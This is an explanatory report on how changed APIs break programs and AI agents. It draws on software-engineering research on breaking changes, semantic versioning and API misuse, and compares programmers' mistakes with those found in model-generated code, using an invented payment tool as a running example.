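# AI agents and changed APIs: what research on programmers predicts and which safeguards carry over

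## What an API promises its callers

An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions, parameters and promised behaviours through which one program uses another. A weather service has an API, and so does the part of an operating system that opens files. Many APIs belong to libraries, which are code that programmers write once for others to reuse. In *What Should Developers Be Aware Of?*, Monperrus, Eichberg and colleagues (2012) divide a library into a public interface that other developers may use and a private implementation whose details they normally never see.

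An API's caller, also called a "client" in the literature, is the program, programmer or agent that uses it. An agent is a language model that acts over several steps by writing code or calling tools and reading the results. Providers change their APIs often, and after a change a caller may stop with an error or keep running and produce wrong results. Software engineers have studied for decades how programmers run into these problems and what helps them recover, and agents now call many of the same APIs.

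### What the signature leaves out

The visible part of a function is its signature, which consists of its name, its parameters and their types. In many languages, a compiler checks each call against the signature before the program runs. The function's contract also includes everything else a caller may rely on or must respect, such as the order of calls, units and error behaviour, whether or not anyone has written it down.

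Software engineers usually split a contract into preconditions and postconditions. *Behavioral subtyping through typed assertions* (2011) defines preconditions as the requirements that callers must satisfy, and postconditions as what the called code guarantees on return. The guarantee holds only if the caller has met the preconditions, so a caller that breaks one can't count on anything, not even an error message. The same paper gives the rule that a replacement component must require no more and promise no less than the original. This is also a reasonable test for a new version of an API, since old callers are safe with any version that passes it.

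Monperrus and colleagues read more than 6,000 pieces of documentation from three large Java code bases, picking passages by words such as "must" and "before". They sorted the rules of use they found into 23 kinds, many of which cannot be expressed in a method's signature. Java has a type for whole numbers but none for whole numbers from 0 to 65535, so the limit on a network port appears only in the documentation. One method for handling cryptographic keys works only after the program has called another, `getKeyStore`. A caller that stores a private key must supply a certificate chain with it, but Java has no way to declare that link between two parameters. Defaults can also be missing from the signature. In one database method, passing the empty value `null` as the catalogue name means that the search is not filtered by catalogue name.

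Breaking these rules has very different consequences. A caller that passes `null` where the documentation forbids it will probably get an error at once, most likely during testing. A caller that shares an unprotected data structure between parallel threads gets erratic bugs that are hard to locate. Java's method for renaming a file reports success or failure in its return value, so a program that ignores the value continues after a failed rename as though the file had its new name. In the user-interface toolkit SWT, one constructor takes an integer built from a fixed list of style constants, and the effect of any other bits is undefined. A program that sets other bits may work for years, then break when the toolkit's designers give those bits a meaning.

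All of these rules were at least written down. Monperrus and colleagues chose libraries from large organisations because their documentation tends to be good, and they cite Arnout and Meyer, who in 2003 recovered unstated contracts from Microsoft's .NET library. *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?* (2023) examined posts about machine-learning libraries on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. In those posts, programmers most often broke limits on a single argument and requirements to make calls in a certain order. People post a question when they have noticed that something is wrong, so mistakes that produce no visible symptom are probably undercounted.

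### Writing code and calling tools

An agent can use an API as a programmer does, by writing code against a library. When the code runs, any errors come back to the agent as text. The code may stay in use long after the agent has finished its task, and it is then an ordinary program that calls the API the same way every time.

The other way is a structured tool call, in which the agent writes no program. It reads a tool definition, made up of a name, a description and a parameter schema, and outputs the tool's name and values for the parameters. Other software runs the call and returns the result to the model as text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a tool as "a contract between deterministic systems and non-deterministic agents". If a user asks whether to bring an umbrella, an agent might call a weather tool, answer from general knowledge or ask where the user is.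 One correct call is therefore weaker evidence that an agent will call the tool correctly again than it would be for a conventional program.

The parameter schema is usually written in JSON Schema. JSON is a plain-text notation for numbers, strings, lists and named fields. A JSON Schema is itself a JSON document, used to "describe and constrain other JSON documents", according to the IETF's draft standard *JSON Schema* (2026). A schema can require that a field exist, that it hold a number, or that the number lie in a certain range.

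Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to external systems, in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP server offers tools. The client, the application that runs the model, requests the server's list of tools and passes the model's calls to the server. In July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

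A schema covers the form of a call and very little of its meaning. *Understanding JSON Schema* (Droettboom, 2023) advises that a sufficiently complex data format needs two checks, one of structure by the schema and one of meaning in ordinary program code. Two sample weather tools in *Tools* (2026), the tools section of the Model Context Protocol specification, illustrate why. One answers in text with a temperature of 72°F. The other returns the number 22.5, and the unit appears only in a description field, "Temperature in celsius". The schema sets the type to "number", so a Fahrenheit reading of 72 would also pass.

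The protocol fixes the order of calls just as loosely. In the specification's shopping example, the tool `create_basket` returns an identifier that the model must later pass to `add_item`. The protocol treats this identifier as an ordinary string, and the specification recommends stating in the description how long a basket lasts, so that the model has this information when it creates one. *DADL* (2026), a proposal for describing tool libraries, notes that MCP standardises how client and tool interact but not the content of the tool catalogue. It also cites research that found most servers to be thin wrappers around existing web services. A change in the underlying web service can therefore alter what a tool does without changing the tool's definition.

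A tool can have a well-formed schema and still omit information about its effects. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from those that users install locally as npm (JavaScript) packages. Only 195 started and answered. They offered 2,766 tools, none of which had a fatal schema error, but 58.8% of the tools carried none of the optional annotations that indicate whether a tool only reads data, can destroy something or is safe to call twice.

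Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, compared tool descriptions with the underlying code across 10,831 servers. They counted 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, 3,093 with no description of the return value and 773 that left out side effects. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, made the comparisons, so the counts are rough. These faults matter because a model that calls a tool receives its name, description and schema but never its implementation, whereas a programmer who doubts a description can often open the source code.

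In practice, agents combine the two ways of using an API. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that existing MCP systems place full schemas and tool outputs in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, leaving less room for the user's request and the model's reasoning. For this reason, Anthropic recommends that agents write code that calls the tools. An agent that does this can make mistakes in its code and can also misunderstand the tools it calls.

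### An invented payment tool and three changes to it

Take an invented tool, `transfer(account, amount)`, which pays a sum of money in dollars. Its definition might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "transfer",
  "description": "Pay an amount in dollars to an account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
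    },
    "required": ["account", "amount"]
  }
}
```

A call with 250 as the amount pays 250 dollars. The word "dollars" occurs once, in the description, and no validator examines it.

**Change A** renames the parameter `amount` to `sum`, which is required. This is a signature change, which a compiler or validator can detect. The server rejects a call in the old form because it lacks `sum`, and returns a message, so no money moves and the caller learns why. This explicit failure depends on `sum` being required. JSON Schema by default accepts fields that it does not list, so if the provider had made `sum` optional, the old call would have passed validation with its `amount` ignored.

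**Change B** keeps the signature but treats `amount` as cents, so the call with 250 now pays 2.50 dollars. The failure is silent because the value is still a number, the server reports success, and the reply is well formed. A change like this, which alters what a call does but not its signature, is a behavioural breaking change. Techniques that force a model's output to fit a schema, such as the one in Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, do not help, because 250 fits the schema before and after the change.

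If the provider also rewrites the description when it makes change B, an agent that loads the new definition can read the word "cents", while a program written last year goes on sending 250. If the provider leaves the description as it was, neither the agent nor the program has any warning.

**Change C** makes `transfer` only queue the payment. The money moves when the caller makes a new call, `confirm(id)`, with the identifier that `transfer` returned. An old caller never makes that second call, so it gets a well-formed reply but the payment isn't made. `transfer` takes the same parameters as before, and the schema cannot express the requirement that `confirm` follow it. An agent that checks the balance, finds it unchanged and repeats the transfer makes matters worse by queuing a second payment.

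### Where a caller's knowledge comes from

After change B, an agent's behavior depends on how it interprets `amount`, and it can draw on four sources to do so. The first is its training on a great deal of code and documentation, which gives it expectations, called priors, about what a function named `transfer` does and which unit it uses. These priors reflect APIs as they were when the training data was collected, and they may come from other companies' payment services.

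A model also gets information about an API from the text in its context, including the tool definition and any documentation that the client or the user supplies. This is the natural place to correct the model's priors, provided that the text is complete. *Define tools*, an Anthropic guide for developers, gives an example of a description so brief that it leaves many questions about the tool's behaviour unanswered. A model that uses such a tool anyway probably fills the gaps from its priors.

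Stored notes, such as a file of instructions, a summary of earlier work or a saved copy of the tool list, carry information from one task to the next, but they can be out of date. Since July 2026, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server attaches a lifetime to its tool list so that clients can keep a copy. In the specification's example, the lifetime is five minutes. Servers can also notify subscribed clients when the list changes. However, if change B arrives without a new description, the list stays the same and the server has no change to announce.

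Call results are the only source of information that comes from the running system. They reveal change B immediately if the reply reads "paid 2.50 dollars", but not if it reads "success".

These sources can contradict one another. After change B, the current definition may read "cents" while last month's notes read "dollars", and the model's prior may match either. Adding more text does not always resolve the conflict, and models sometimes follow a prior against an explicit instruction. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) gave six language models access to external information through MCP and found that their accuracy fell by 9.5% on average across three kinds of task, which the paper attributes to friction between the retrieved text and the models' own reasoning. This shows that a model given more information may not use it well. It is weak evidence of how often an agent would mishandle `transfer`,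 because the models are now more than a year old and the tasks did not involve changed APIs.

A programmer has the same four sources in different proportions. Experience takes the place of training and covers far fewer libraries, but it keeps growing, and someone who has once paid only a hundredth of an invoice will probably remember it. An agent keeps such a lesson only if something stores it and loads it again. But an agent normally receives the tool definition with every task, whereas a programmer may have read the documentation once, years ago, or copied a working call from a colleague.

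The overlap is a reason to expect that research on programmers applies to agents, but because the proportions differ, each finding needs to be checked first. Which findings about programmers predict what agents do when an API changes as in A, B or C, and which safeguards work for both programmers and agents?

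## How API changes break callers, with and without an error

Anyone who runs an agent on a changed API should first classify the change, because a remedy for one kind may not work for another. For example, a validator stops an old call after change A but not after change B. It is useful to start by asking whether the change alters the signature or only the behaviour behind it, and whether a caller that carries on as before gets an error.

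### A grid of changes

| | Old caller gets an error (explicit failure) | Old caller gets a normal reply (silent failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature change | Change A, with `sum` required | Change A, with `sum` optional |
| Behavioural change | A function rejects a value that it used to accept | Changes B and C |

In *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 97 studies and concluded that compilers catch most signature changes in typed languages, while behavioural changes surface only when the program runs. They also sort failures by whether they appear when the code compiles, when its compiled parts link together or when it runs. For an agent, the last category is too coarse because it includes both exceptions, whose messages the agent can read, and wrong results with no message.

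Signature changes can also fail silently. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a JavaScript function, `userinfo`, that takes its options in a single object. Its maintainers renamed the option `verb` to `method` and kept GET as the default. A caller that still sets `verb` to POST gets no error, because JavaScript ignores the unknown field and the function uses GET. This is an example of change A in working code, with an optional parameter.

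Behavioural changes can cause an error, as when a Java method that used to return `null` for a missing key starts to throw an exception, but many produce no error. Chen and colleagues give an example from Scikit-Learn, a Python library for machine learning, which changed the default value of one classifier setting in version 0.22. The same client code's accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.82 after the upgrade, without an exception or a failed test, so a caller who had drawn conclusions from the earlier score had no reason to revisit them. According to *Who Broke Me?* (2026), Montandon and colleagues found that changed defaults in Scikit-Learn affect 35% of the client programs they analysed.

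Change C has a counterpart in Android 4.4, where a program must call a method to update the padding before displaying date information. Without that call, the display is clipped.

One change can also belong in different cells depending on the call. Suppose the payment server accepts only whole numbers of cents after change B. A call with 250 pays 2.50 dollars and reports success, while a call with 19.99 fails with an error. Someone who tests the agent only with 19.99 will conclude that the change always causes an error.

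### How common each kind is

The easiest changes to count are those that maintainers have written down. Lam, Dietrich and Pearce (2020), in *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning*, sorted the 77 breaking changes that Microsoft documented between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its .NET platform. In 31 of them a component behaved differently or required an additional action from its callers. Another 30 steered callers to a replacement API, and 19 removed a published API. (Some changes fell into more than one category.)

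Kong and colleagues found a larger share of behavioural changes among npm packages. They randomly sampled 381 projects with more than 50 GitHub stars and collected from their histories 1,519 changes that the maintainers had marked as breaking and given a reason for. Of these, 68.1% changed behaviour. Removals made up 13.9%, changed signatures 8.8% and renamings 7.3%. The most common behavioural changes altered how a function handles an option's value or what it does when the caller leaves a value out.

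Part of the difference between .NET and npm comes from the language. Plain JavaScript declares no types, so when a function stopped accepting `null`, Kong and colleagues had to count the change as behavioural. A TypeScript declaration could have shown it in the signature. Both counts also miss changes that maintainers made without realising it, because maintainers couldn't document them. Most of these are probably behavioural, since a removed function is hard to overlook.

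A project's own tests can miss even documented breaking changes. When Kong and colleagues ran each project's earlier tests on the changed code, the tests caught 81% of 2,724 such changes. They missed the removal of an option for following redirects, for example, because the option has an effect only when a web server answers with a redirect, and no test covered that case.

The largest studies deal mainly with signatures, because a program can compare them automatically. Chen and colleagues reviewed studies on the nature of breaking changes, of which 18 examined signature changes and only nine examined behavioural ones. Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (*Breaking Bad?*, 2021) studied upgrades in Maven Central, the main public repository of Java libraries. Their tool compared the compiled code of adjacent versions across 119,879 upgrades, looking for 31 kinds of change that can stop old compiled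 code from linking to the new version. It found at least one in 22.0% of the upgrades, most often a removal.

Ochoa and colleagues then measured how often such changes would break callers. In a random sample of 15,701 cases in which a program depended on the older version of a library, upgrading to the next version would have broken the program in 7.9% of cases. Most programs didn't use the part of the library that had changed, but those that did were very likely to break.

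The contrast between changes and callers is sharper in the Go language. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identified 363,428 breaking changes in open-source libraries and found that 96.9% of them affected no client program. The other 3.1% may affect 33.3% of the client programs examined, because a few of the changes hit parts that many programs use. The 33.3% is not comparable with the 7.9% for Java, because it covers only the 151,589 programs that depended on a library whose next minor or patch upgrade contained a breaking change.

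Some of the failures in the Go figures are also likely to be silent. In 37.2% of the cases where a change affected a client program, a constant's value had changed. Code that uses the constant will usually still compile, but it will run with a different value from the one its author expected.

There is less evidence on purely behavioural changes. Chen and colleagues report the results of a 2017 study by Mostafa and colleagues, which examined 296 behavioural incompatibilities in Java libraries. Of these, 54.7% changed a returned value, 35.5% changed which exceptions a method throws, and 9.8% changed stored state or side effects. About a third were hard to detect because a test would need to do more than check one simple value. That third caused 60 of the 112 real bugs that the researchers traced to behavioural incompatibilities. Callers usually make the repair themselves. *A Study on Behavioral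 Backward Incompatibility Bugs in Java Software Libraries*, which covers 126 bug reports, found that the client's developers fixed 67% of the client bugs that were fixed.

Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues (2024) provide the closest measurement of how often a behavioural change causes an error, in *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications*. They took 8,086 Java projects whose tests all passed, updated 30,548 dependencies to the latest stable version and ran the tests again. Tests failed after 2.30% of the updates. Among the failing tests they analysed, 59.35% stopped with an exception or similar error. The other 40.65% failed only because a result did not match the test's expected value, so outside a test the program would have carried on with that result.

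The true share of silent failures must be higher than 40.65%, because a test detects one only if it checks for the right value. Jayasuriya and colleagues found no test suite in 43.25% of the projects they first considered.

An error does not always help, either. Jayasuriya and colleagues studied exceptions that report a broken precondition and found that about half lacked the information needed to deal with the problem. Almost all of them arose deep inside the library, far from the function the client had called. A programmer can trace such an error through the library's source, but an agent that has only the message may repair the wrong thing.

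### What a version number can and cannot tell a caller

Semantic versioning is a convention that library developers use to warn callers about breaking changes. A version number has three parts, as in 2.4.1. The developer raises the first part, the major version, when a release may break existing callers. They raise the second, the minor version, when they add features that leave old calls working, and the third, the patch version, when they make compatible bug fixes. While the major version is 0, any release may break existing callers.

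Many callers rely on this convention to let software decide when to upgrade. As Lam and colleagues explain, a program can declare that it accepts any version matching 1.2.*, and a package manager then installs new patch versions automatically. A breaking change in a patch release can therefore reach a program even if its developers change nothing.

Breaking changes are common. The table gives the share of upgrades in which Ochoa and colleagues (for Java) and Li and colleagues (for Go) found at least one.

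| Upgrade | Java, Maven Central | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 61.8% | 59.6% |
| Minor | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| Patch | 14.6% | 25.1% |
| Early development (0.x) | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Minor and patch together | 20.1% | 28.6% |

Ochoa and colleagues also report that 83.4% of Java upgrades comply with the convention, and the figure in the Go study is 86.3%. These figures slightly overstate how well libraries follow the convention, because every major and every 0.x upgrade counts as compliant whatever it contains. The bottom row is more relevant to a caller deciding whether to accept a minor or patch release. However, the share of minor and patch releases in Maven Central with a breaking change fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

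All these percentages are minimums, because the tools used to measure them miss nearly every change of behaviour. Mostafa and colleagues, cited by Ochoa and colleagues, found behavioural incompatibilities in 76.5% of the releases they analysed. That figure comes from a much smaller set of libraries, and many of the incompatibilities may never have affected a caller. In a study of callers, Jayasuriya and colleagues found that 48.35% of the behavioural breaks they detected came in minor updates and 18.27% in patch updates, where the convention allows none. *I depended on you and you broke me* (2023) reports that breaking changes from minor and patch releases affected 11.7% of client packages in npm.

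Better discipline would reduce the violations but not end them. Developers choose a version number based on what they believe the release changes, so the number can't reflect a change they haven't noticed. Lam and colleagues describe a correct fix to date handling in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. The developers released the fix as a minor version, but it still caused problems in programs that used the library.

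Tools that Java developers already use can work out a suitable version number from the signatures alone. Changes in behaviour are harder to detect, since no program can decide in every case whether two versions of a piece of code behave alike. A cautious tool would raise the major version for many harmless changes, and Lam and colleagues expect that developers would eventually ignore its warnings. To find out whether behaviour has changed, a caller has to run the old and new versions and compare the results, a method this report returns to when it discusses repairing callers.

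### Callers rely on more than the contract

Some changes break callers even though the provider has kept every promise. Software engineers explain this with Hyrum's law. As Chen and colleagues put it, some client will eventually depend on any observable behaviour, including bugs.

The web browser Firefox uses a library called fontconfig to select fonts. In 2013, a new version of fontconfig began to reject empty filenames, and Firefox stopped displaying fonts correctly. The documentation didn't specify whether a filename could be empty, so neither side had clearly broken a rule. The library's developers changed the code to accept empty filenames again and documented this behavior, which had previously been an accident of the implementation.

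Callers also depend on the format of error messages. Kong and colleagues describe a JavaScript library whose error messages were JSON text, which callers parsed. The maintainers then changed the library to parse the message and attach its fields to the error object, presumably as a convenience. This broke every caller that still parsed the message.

An agent that calls tools would probably survive a change like that, because a language model can read a message in either form. The same flexibility should help with renamed fields in a reply. But an agent can depend on other behavior that the provider never promised. Suppose a search tool has always listed the newest invoice first, although its description promises no order, and the agent's stored notes read "take the first result". If the provider changes the order, the agent pays the wrong invoice, even though neither the tool's definition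 nor its documented contract has changed.

### When the provider controls the upgrade

A developer can pin a library's version, meaning that the program keeps using the same release until someone changes the setting. The developer then knows when an upgrade is happening and can read the release notes and run the tests at that point. If something fails, the developer can normally go back to the old version.

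A hosted tool runs on the provider's computers, so when the provider replaces the code, the next call gets the new behaviour. The caller usually can't pin the old version or compare the new one with it, unless the provider keeps several versions running. The change can happen in the middle of a task, so that an agent makes one transfer in dollars and the next in cents.

A user who installs a Model Context Protocol server as an npm package can pin the package to one version, but can't pin any web service that the server wraps.

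Callers of libraries also protect themselves by putting off upgrades. In one set of Java projects covered by Chen and colleagues' review, developers ignored 69% of new releases. The reviewers suggest that this partly explains the low rates of breakage seen in practice. A caller of a hosted tool can't skip a release, so breakage rates for libraries may understate the caller's risk.

Of the APIs covered in this literature, web APIs are the most like hosted tools. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 3,075 web APIs, 1,211 of which had removed a path (the address at which a caller reaches a function) without first marking it as deprecated. The most frequent breaking change was a change to the type of a property in the response, which occurred in 714 of the APIs. Providers also change authentication rules and limits on the number of calls, neither of which appears in a function's signature.

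Most of these percentages describe open-source libraries, mainly in Java and Go, so none of them is a forecast for an agent. Ochoa and colleagues warn that their results may not hold even for other programming languages. A census of changes in MCP servers, discussed below with the tests of agents, is a closer guide.

Agents are also likely to have a different mix of failures from programs. An agent that loads the current tool definition before each task can use the new name `sum`, so change A may not affect it, while an old program fails until somebody edits it. Loading the definition doesn't help the agent with changes B and C if the description stays the same. Silent changes may therefore make up a larger share of the changes that harm tool-calling agents than of those that harm programs. When an agent writes code against a library, the installed version may be newer than the model's training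 data, so the agent's first call can be out of date even though nobody has upgraded anything.

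## Programmers' API mistakes and which of them language models repeat

After classifying a change, someone who runs an agent needs to anticipate the agent's mistakes. An API misuse is any use of an API that violates its contract, and software engineers have been collecting programmers' misuses for about two decades. Language models repeat several of them, as one might expect, since the models learned to program largely from code that people wrote. They also call functions that do not exist, a mistake that hardly appears in the catalogues of human misuse.

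### What programmers leave out and what they add

Amann, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors*, built a classification of API misuses called MUC. They started from 90 misuses of Java APIs, which they had found by reading more than 1,200 bug reports and surveying developers, and added ten based on published studies of usage rules. They labelled each misuse by the part of the code involved and whether that part was missing or redundant.

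| Part of the code | Missing | Redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Method call | 30 | 13 |
| Condition | 48 | 6 |
| Iteration | 1 | 1 |
| Exception handling | 10 | 1 |

The counts total more than 100 because one misuse can break several rules. Most of the missing conditions were `null` checks (25) or checks of some other value or state (21).

After change C, every old caller of `transfer` commits the misuse of a missing call, because the new contract requires a second line:

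```python
payment_id = transfer("ACME", 250)
confirm(payment_id)            # missing in the old program
```

Amann and colleagues give a similar example from Java. A program adds elements to a window but does not call `validate()`, so the elements do not appear. Like the old payment program, it keeps running without an error.

A redundant call is one that the contract forbids at that point or makes unnecessary. This Java loop removes items from a list while going through the same list:

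```java
for (Order order : orders) {
    if (order.isPaid()) orders.remove(order);   // forbidden inside this loop
}
```

Java throws an exception at the next step of the loop. The documentation explains the rule thoroughly, but programmers still break it. Amann and colleagues reviewed the top 5% of 2,854 Stack Overflow threads about this exception, and 57% of those asked how to fix this mistake. An agent also makes a redundant call, though a more expensive one, when it repeats a transfer after change C because the balance has not changed.

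Missing conditions are the largest class. In the next example, the program must check that a price list contains an item before it uses the price:

```java
if (prices.containsKey("tea")) {       // missing in the misuse
    total += prices.get("tea");
}
```

Iteration matters when a program has to check something more than once. Java's `wait()` can return before the condition that the program is waiting for holds, so the check belongs in a loop:

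```java
while (!paid) {                        // the misuse has "if" here
    account.wait();
}
```

Missing exception handling means that the program takes no action to recover from a possible error. A common case is a file that stays open after something has gone wrong:

```java
Reader file = new FileReader("invoices.txt");
try {
    process(file);
} finally {
    file.close();                      // missing in the misuse
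}
```

The counts describe a collection of bugs that cannot include those nobody noticed or reported, so they do not measure how often programmers make each mistake. The classification also has no class for a wrong value. Amann and colleagues treat arithmetic operators as calls, so after change B an old caller could be labelled as missing a multiplication by 100, but this label would not help anyone find the mistake.

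### Calls that are right for some data and wrong for other data

In *An Empirical Study of API Misuses of Data-Centric Libraries* (2024), Galappaththi, Nadi and Treude read 345 Stack Overflow posts and 358 commits (recorded changes to a project's code) involving five Python libraries for numerical work, data analysis, machine learning and plotting. They found 49 misuses. In 55% of these, the same call would have been correct with different data.

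In the plotting library seaborn, for example, a programmer can choose colours with `set_palette` and then colour the points of a plot according to a column of the data. If the column contains words such as "zero" and "one", seaborn uses the chosen colours. If it contains numbers, seaborn uses its own colours instead. The code is the same in both cases, and neither produces an error.

Wrong output without an error accounted for 35% of the misuses, and crashes for 41%. Galappaththi and colleagues illustrate the silent kind with a case from an earlier study of deep-learning libraries. A programmer needs to turn a table of two rows and three columns into one of three rows and two columns. Two functions, `transpose` and `reshape`, return a table of that size. For a table with the rows 1 2 3 and 4 5 6, they give:

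```
transpose        reshape
  1  4             1  2
  2  5             3  4
  3  6             5  6
```

Only `transpose` keeps the numbers in the positions that the following multiplication requires. A check of the table's dimensions passes either way.

These misuses differ from those in Amann and colleagues' collection in the part of the code involved. Parameters were the most frequent source, accounting for 51% of cases. In 39% of cases, the code broke a rule stated in the library's documentation.

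Because these mistakes depend on the data, a program generated by an agent can pass a test with one file and silently fail with the next. The test data should therefore vary in type as well as in value.

Misused cryptography also often produces no error, because a program that encrypts badly still runs. In 2013, Egele and colleagues checked thousands of Android apps against six basic rules, such as never writing an encryption key into the program as a constant. Most of the apps that used cryptography broke at least one rule.

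*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) measured this kind of misuse in code written by language models. Two models each wrote 1,080 Java programs for security tasks, with no guidance beyond the task. At least one misuse was detected in 36.6% of the valid programs from GPT-5.5 and 58.5% of those from Llama-3.3-70B, an older model. We can't tell from these figures whether models or programmers are more careful, because the Android apps were complete products and the Java programs were answers to set tasks. But this kind of misuse does persist in a 2026 model.

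### Four kinds of mistake in completed calls

*Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the catalogues of programmers' mistakes. The researchers chose 3,000 different APIs each from Python and Java code on GitHub. For each API, they hid either the method name or its arguments and had three models fill the gap. Answers that differed from the original code became candidates for manual inspection. The researchers report annotating 3,209 method misuses and 3,492 parameter misuses, which they sorted into four types.

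- **Wrong intent**: the model chooses a real function that does something else. In one case it used `np.abs`, which removes the minus signs from a list of numbers, where the program needed the length of a vector.
- **Invented elements**: the method or parameter does not exist. The paper calls this hallucination. One model called a Java method `setCubic` that the library does not have.
- **Missing items**: the model leaves out a required method or parameter, such as the second of two arguments that a Java method needs.
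- **Redundant items**: the model adds an unnecessary call or argument, such as a call to `initialize()` after a method that has already done the initialisation.

The table gives the percentage of each type. The last column covers answers that differed from the original but that the annotators accepted.

| Model | Gap | Wrong intent | Invented | Missing | Redundant | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
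| StarCoder-7B | Java method | 27.0 | 34.6 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 16.9 |
| | Java parameters | 5.5 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 8.2 | 28.0 |
| | Python method | 30.4 | 40.9 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 20.4 |
| | Python parameters | 7.4 | 31.3 | 26.5 | 14.8 | 20.0 |
| Copilot | Java method | 22.0 | 29.0 | 12.5 | 12.0 | 24.5 |
| | Java parameters | 4.0 | 39.0 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 35.0 |
| | Python method | 25.0 | 33.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 27.3 |
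| | Python parameters | 6.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 12.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Java method | 20.5 | 26.8 | 11.7 | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| | Java parameters | 4.2 | 33.5 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 43.0 |
| | Python method | 23.6 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 32.5 |
| | Python parameters | 6.5 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 10.7 | 34.4 |

Inventing an API element is the most common misuse in ten of the twelve rows. In the other two, Copilot and Qwen2.5-Coder more often left out a Python parameter than invented one. Choosing a real but unsuitable element is more common with methods (20% to 30% of the inspected answers) than with parameters (4% to 7%).

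These are shares of only the answers that did not match the original method, so they are much higher than the error rates across all answers. Qwen2.5-Coder reproduced the original Python method in 85.4% of cases. If the annotated answers are typical of the remaining 14.6%, the model invented a method in about 4% of all Python gaps. The same calculation for Java gives about 10%. These estimates are rough, partly because the paper also gives 1,200 as the number of failures sampled for annotation.

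The rates are out of date, because Zhuo and colleagues began their experiments in early 2024 with two small open models and a version of GitHub Copilot based on GPT-4. All three completed code in an editor, whereas a current agent can read documentation, run its code and correct it. At least two of the types of mistake still occur, as developers continue to report that AI-generated code calls unsuitable or non-existent functions.

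### The human classes, one by one

Those reports come from Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*. They searched GitHub for commit messages in which developers blamed an AI tool for a fault, read conversations in which ChatGPT apologised for a mistake, and interviewed 20 developers and researchers. After discarding false matches, they had 230 commits, 453 ChatGPT exchanges and 185 interview passages, which they sorted into 87 types of fault. The commits date from January 2022 to October 2025, so the collection includes faults from both old and fairly recent models.

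The next table puts Amann and colleagues' classes beside the nearest types in AI-generated code.

| Class | Programmers (Amann and colleagues) | AI-generated code (Tufano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing call | 30 | Uninitialised variable or object 5, missing clean-up 2 |
| Redundant call | 13 | Only a broader type, duplicated or unneeded code |
| Missing condition | 48 | Unhandled edge case 44 |
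| Missing iteration | 1 | No close match |
| Missing exception handling | 10 | Inadequate error handling or defensive checks 13 |
| Wrong API | No class | 36 |
| Wrong parameters | No class | 32 |
| Non-existent function or attribute | No class | 69 |

The numbers in a row are not directly comparable. Amann and colleagues collected bugs in Java, mostly from real projects. Tufano and colleagues collected faults of every kind, in many languages, that a developer had noticed and attributed to an AI tool. Zhuo and colleagues inspected every type of wrong answer, noticed or not, but only at one gap in the code. The comparison can therefore show whether a class of mistake exists in model-written code, but only sometimes whether it is common.

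Language models clearly repeat the mistake of **missing conditions**. The code works with the input the developer had in mind but fails when a value is absent or malformed. In a typical conversation, a developer reported the error "firstBatch.items is not iterable", and ChatGPT added a check that `items` exists and is a list. Tufano and colleagues found such faults in about the same proportion of commits as of conversations, which means that many of them get past the developer's first look.

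**Missing exception handling** is another mistake that language models repeat, and developers seem to notice it late. Of the 13 cases, 12 come from commits and one from a conversation, although the collection contains almost twice as many exchanges as commits. A missing error handler has no effect until an error occurs, usually after the code is in use.

It is harder to judge how often models leave out calls (**missing calls**). Zhuo and colleagues labelled 3% to 12.5% of the inspected method answers as missing something, but they only tested places where the original programmer had written a call, so a model had no opportunity to omit an entire line elsewhere. Tufano and colleagues have no separate type for a missing call, and the nearest types contain few cases. This could mean that models omit fewer calls than programmers do, or that developers describe the result as an incomplete feature,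 a type with 44 cases. Neither study measures how often a model would leave out `confirm` after change C, so anyone who depends on such a call would need to test for it directly.

**Redundant calls** appeared in 5% to 12% of the model-written method answers that Zhuo and colleagues inspected. Their example is a second initialisation, which has no effect. Some of the human examples crash the program, so redundant calls may be less harmful in code completed by models. But an agent that repeats a tool call can pay an invoice twice.

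**Iteration** mistakes are too rare in both collections to support any conclusion. The closest case in Tufano and colleagues' collection is a single loop that never ended. They also report seven faults in coordinating parallel work. Amann and colleagues count such faults under conditions and have only one missing and one redundant case. Seven cases are too few to show that the problem is growing.

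**Data-dependent misuse** has a partial counterpart in language models. One developer used ChatGPT to write a program that extracts items from receipts. Each time a receipt with a new layout failed, ChatGPT changed the search pattern to fit it, so the program was always fitted to receipts it had already processed. The later changes caused crashes. Tufano and colleagues do not say how many of their cases are data-dependent in Galappaththi and colleagues' sense, so there is no figure for models to compare with the 55%.

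Programmers also choose wrong APIs and wrong parameters, although the MUC classification omits both mistakes. A programmer who uses `reshape` instead of `transpose` makes the same mistake as a model that calls an API that doesn't do what was intended. Parameter mistakes caused half of the misuses in the data-centric libraries. In AI-generated code, wrong parameters deserve special attention because developers often find them only after committing the code. Of the 32 cases, 16 come from commits and 12 from conversations.

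### Invented functions and values

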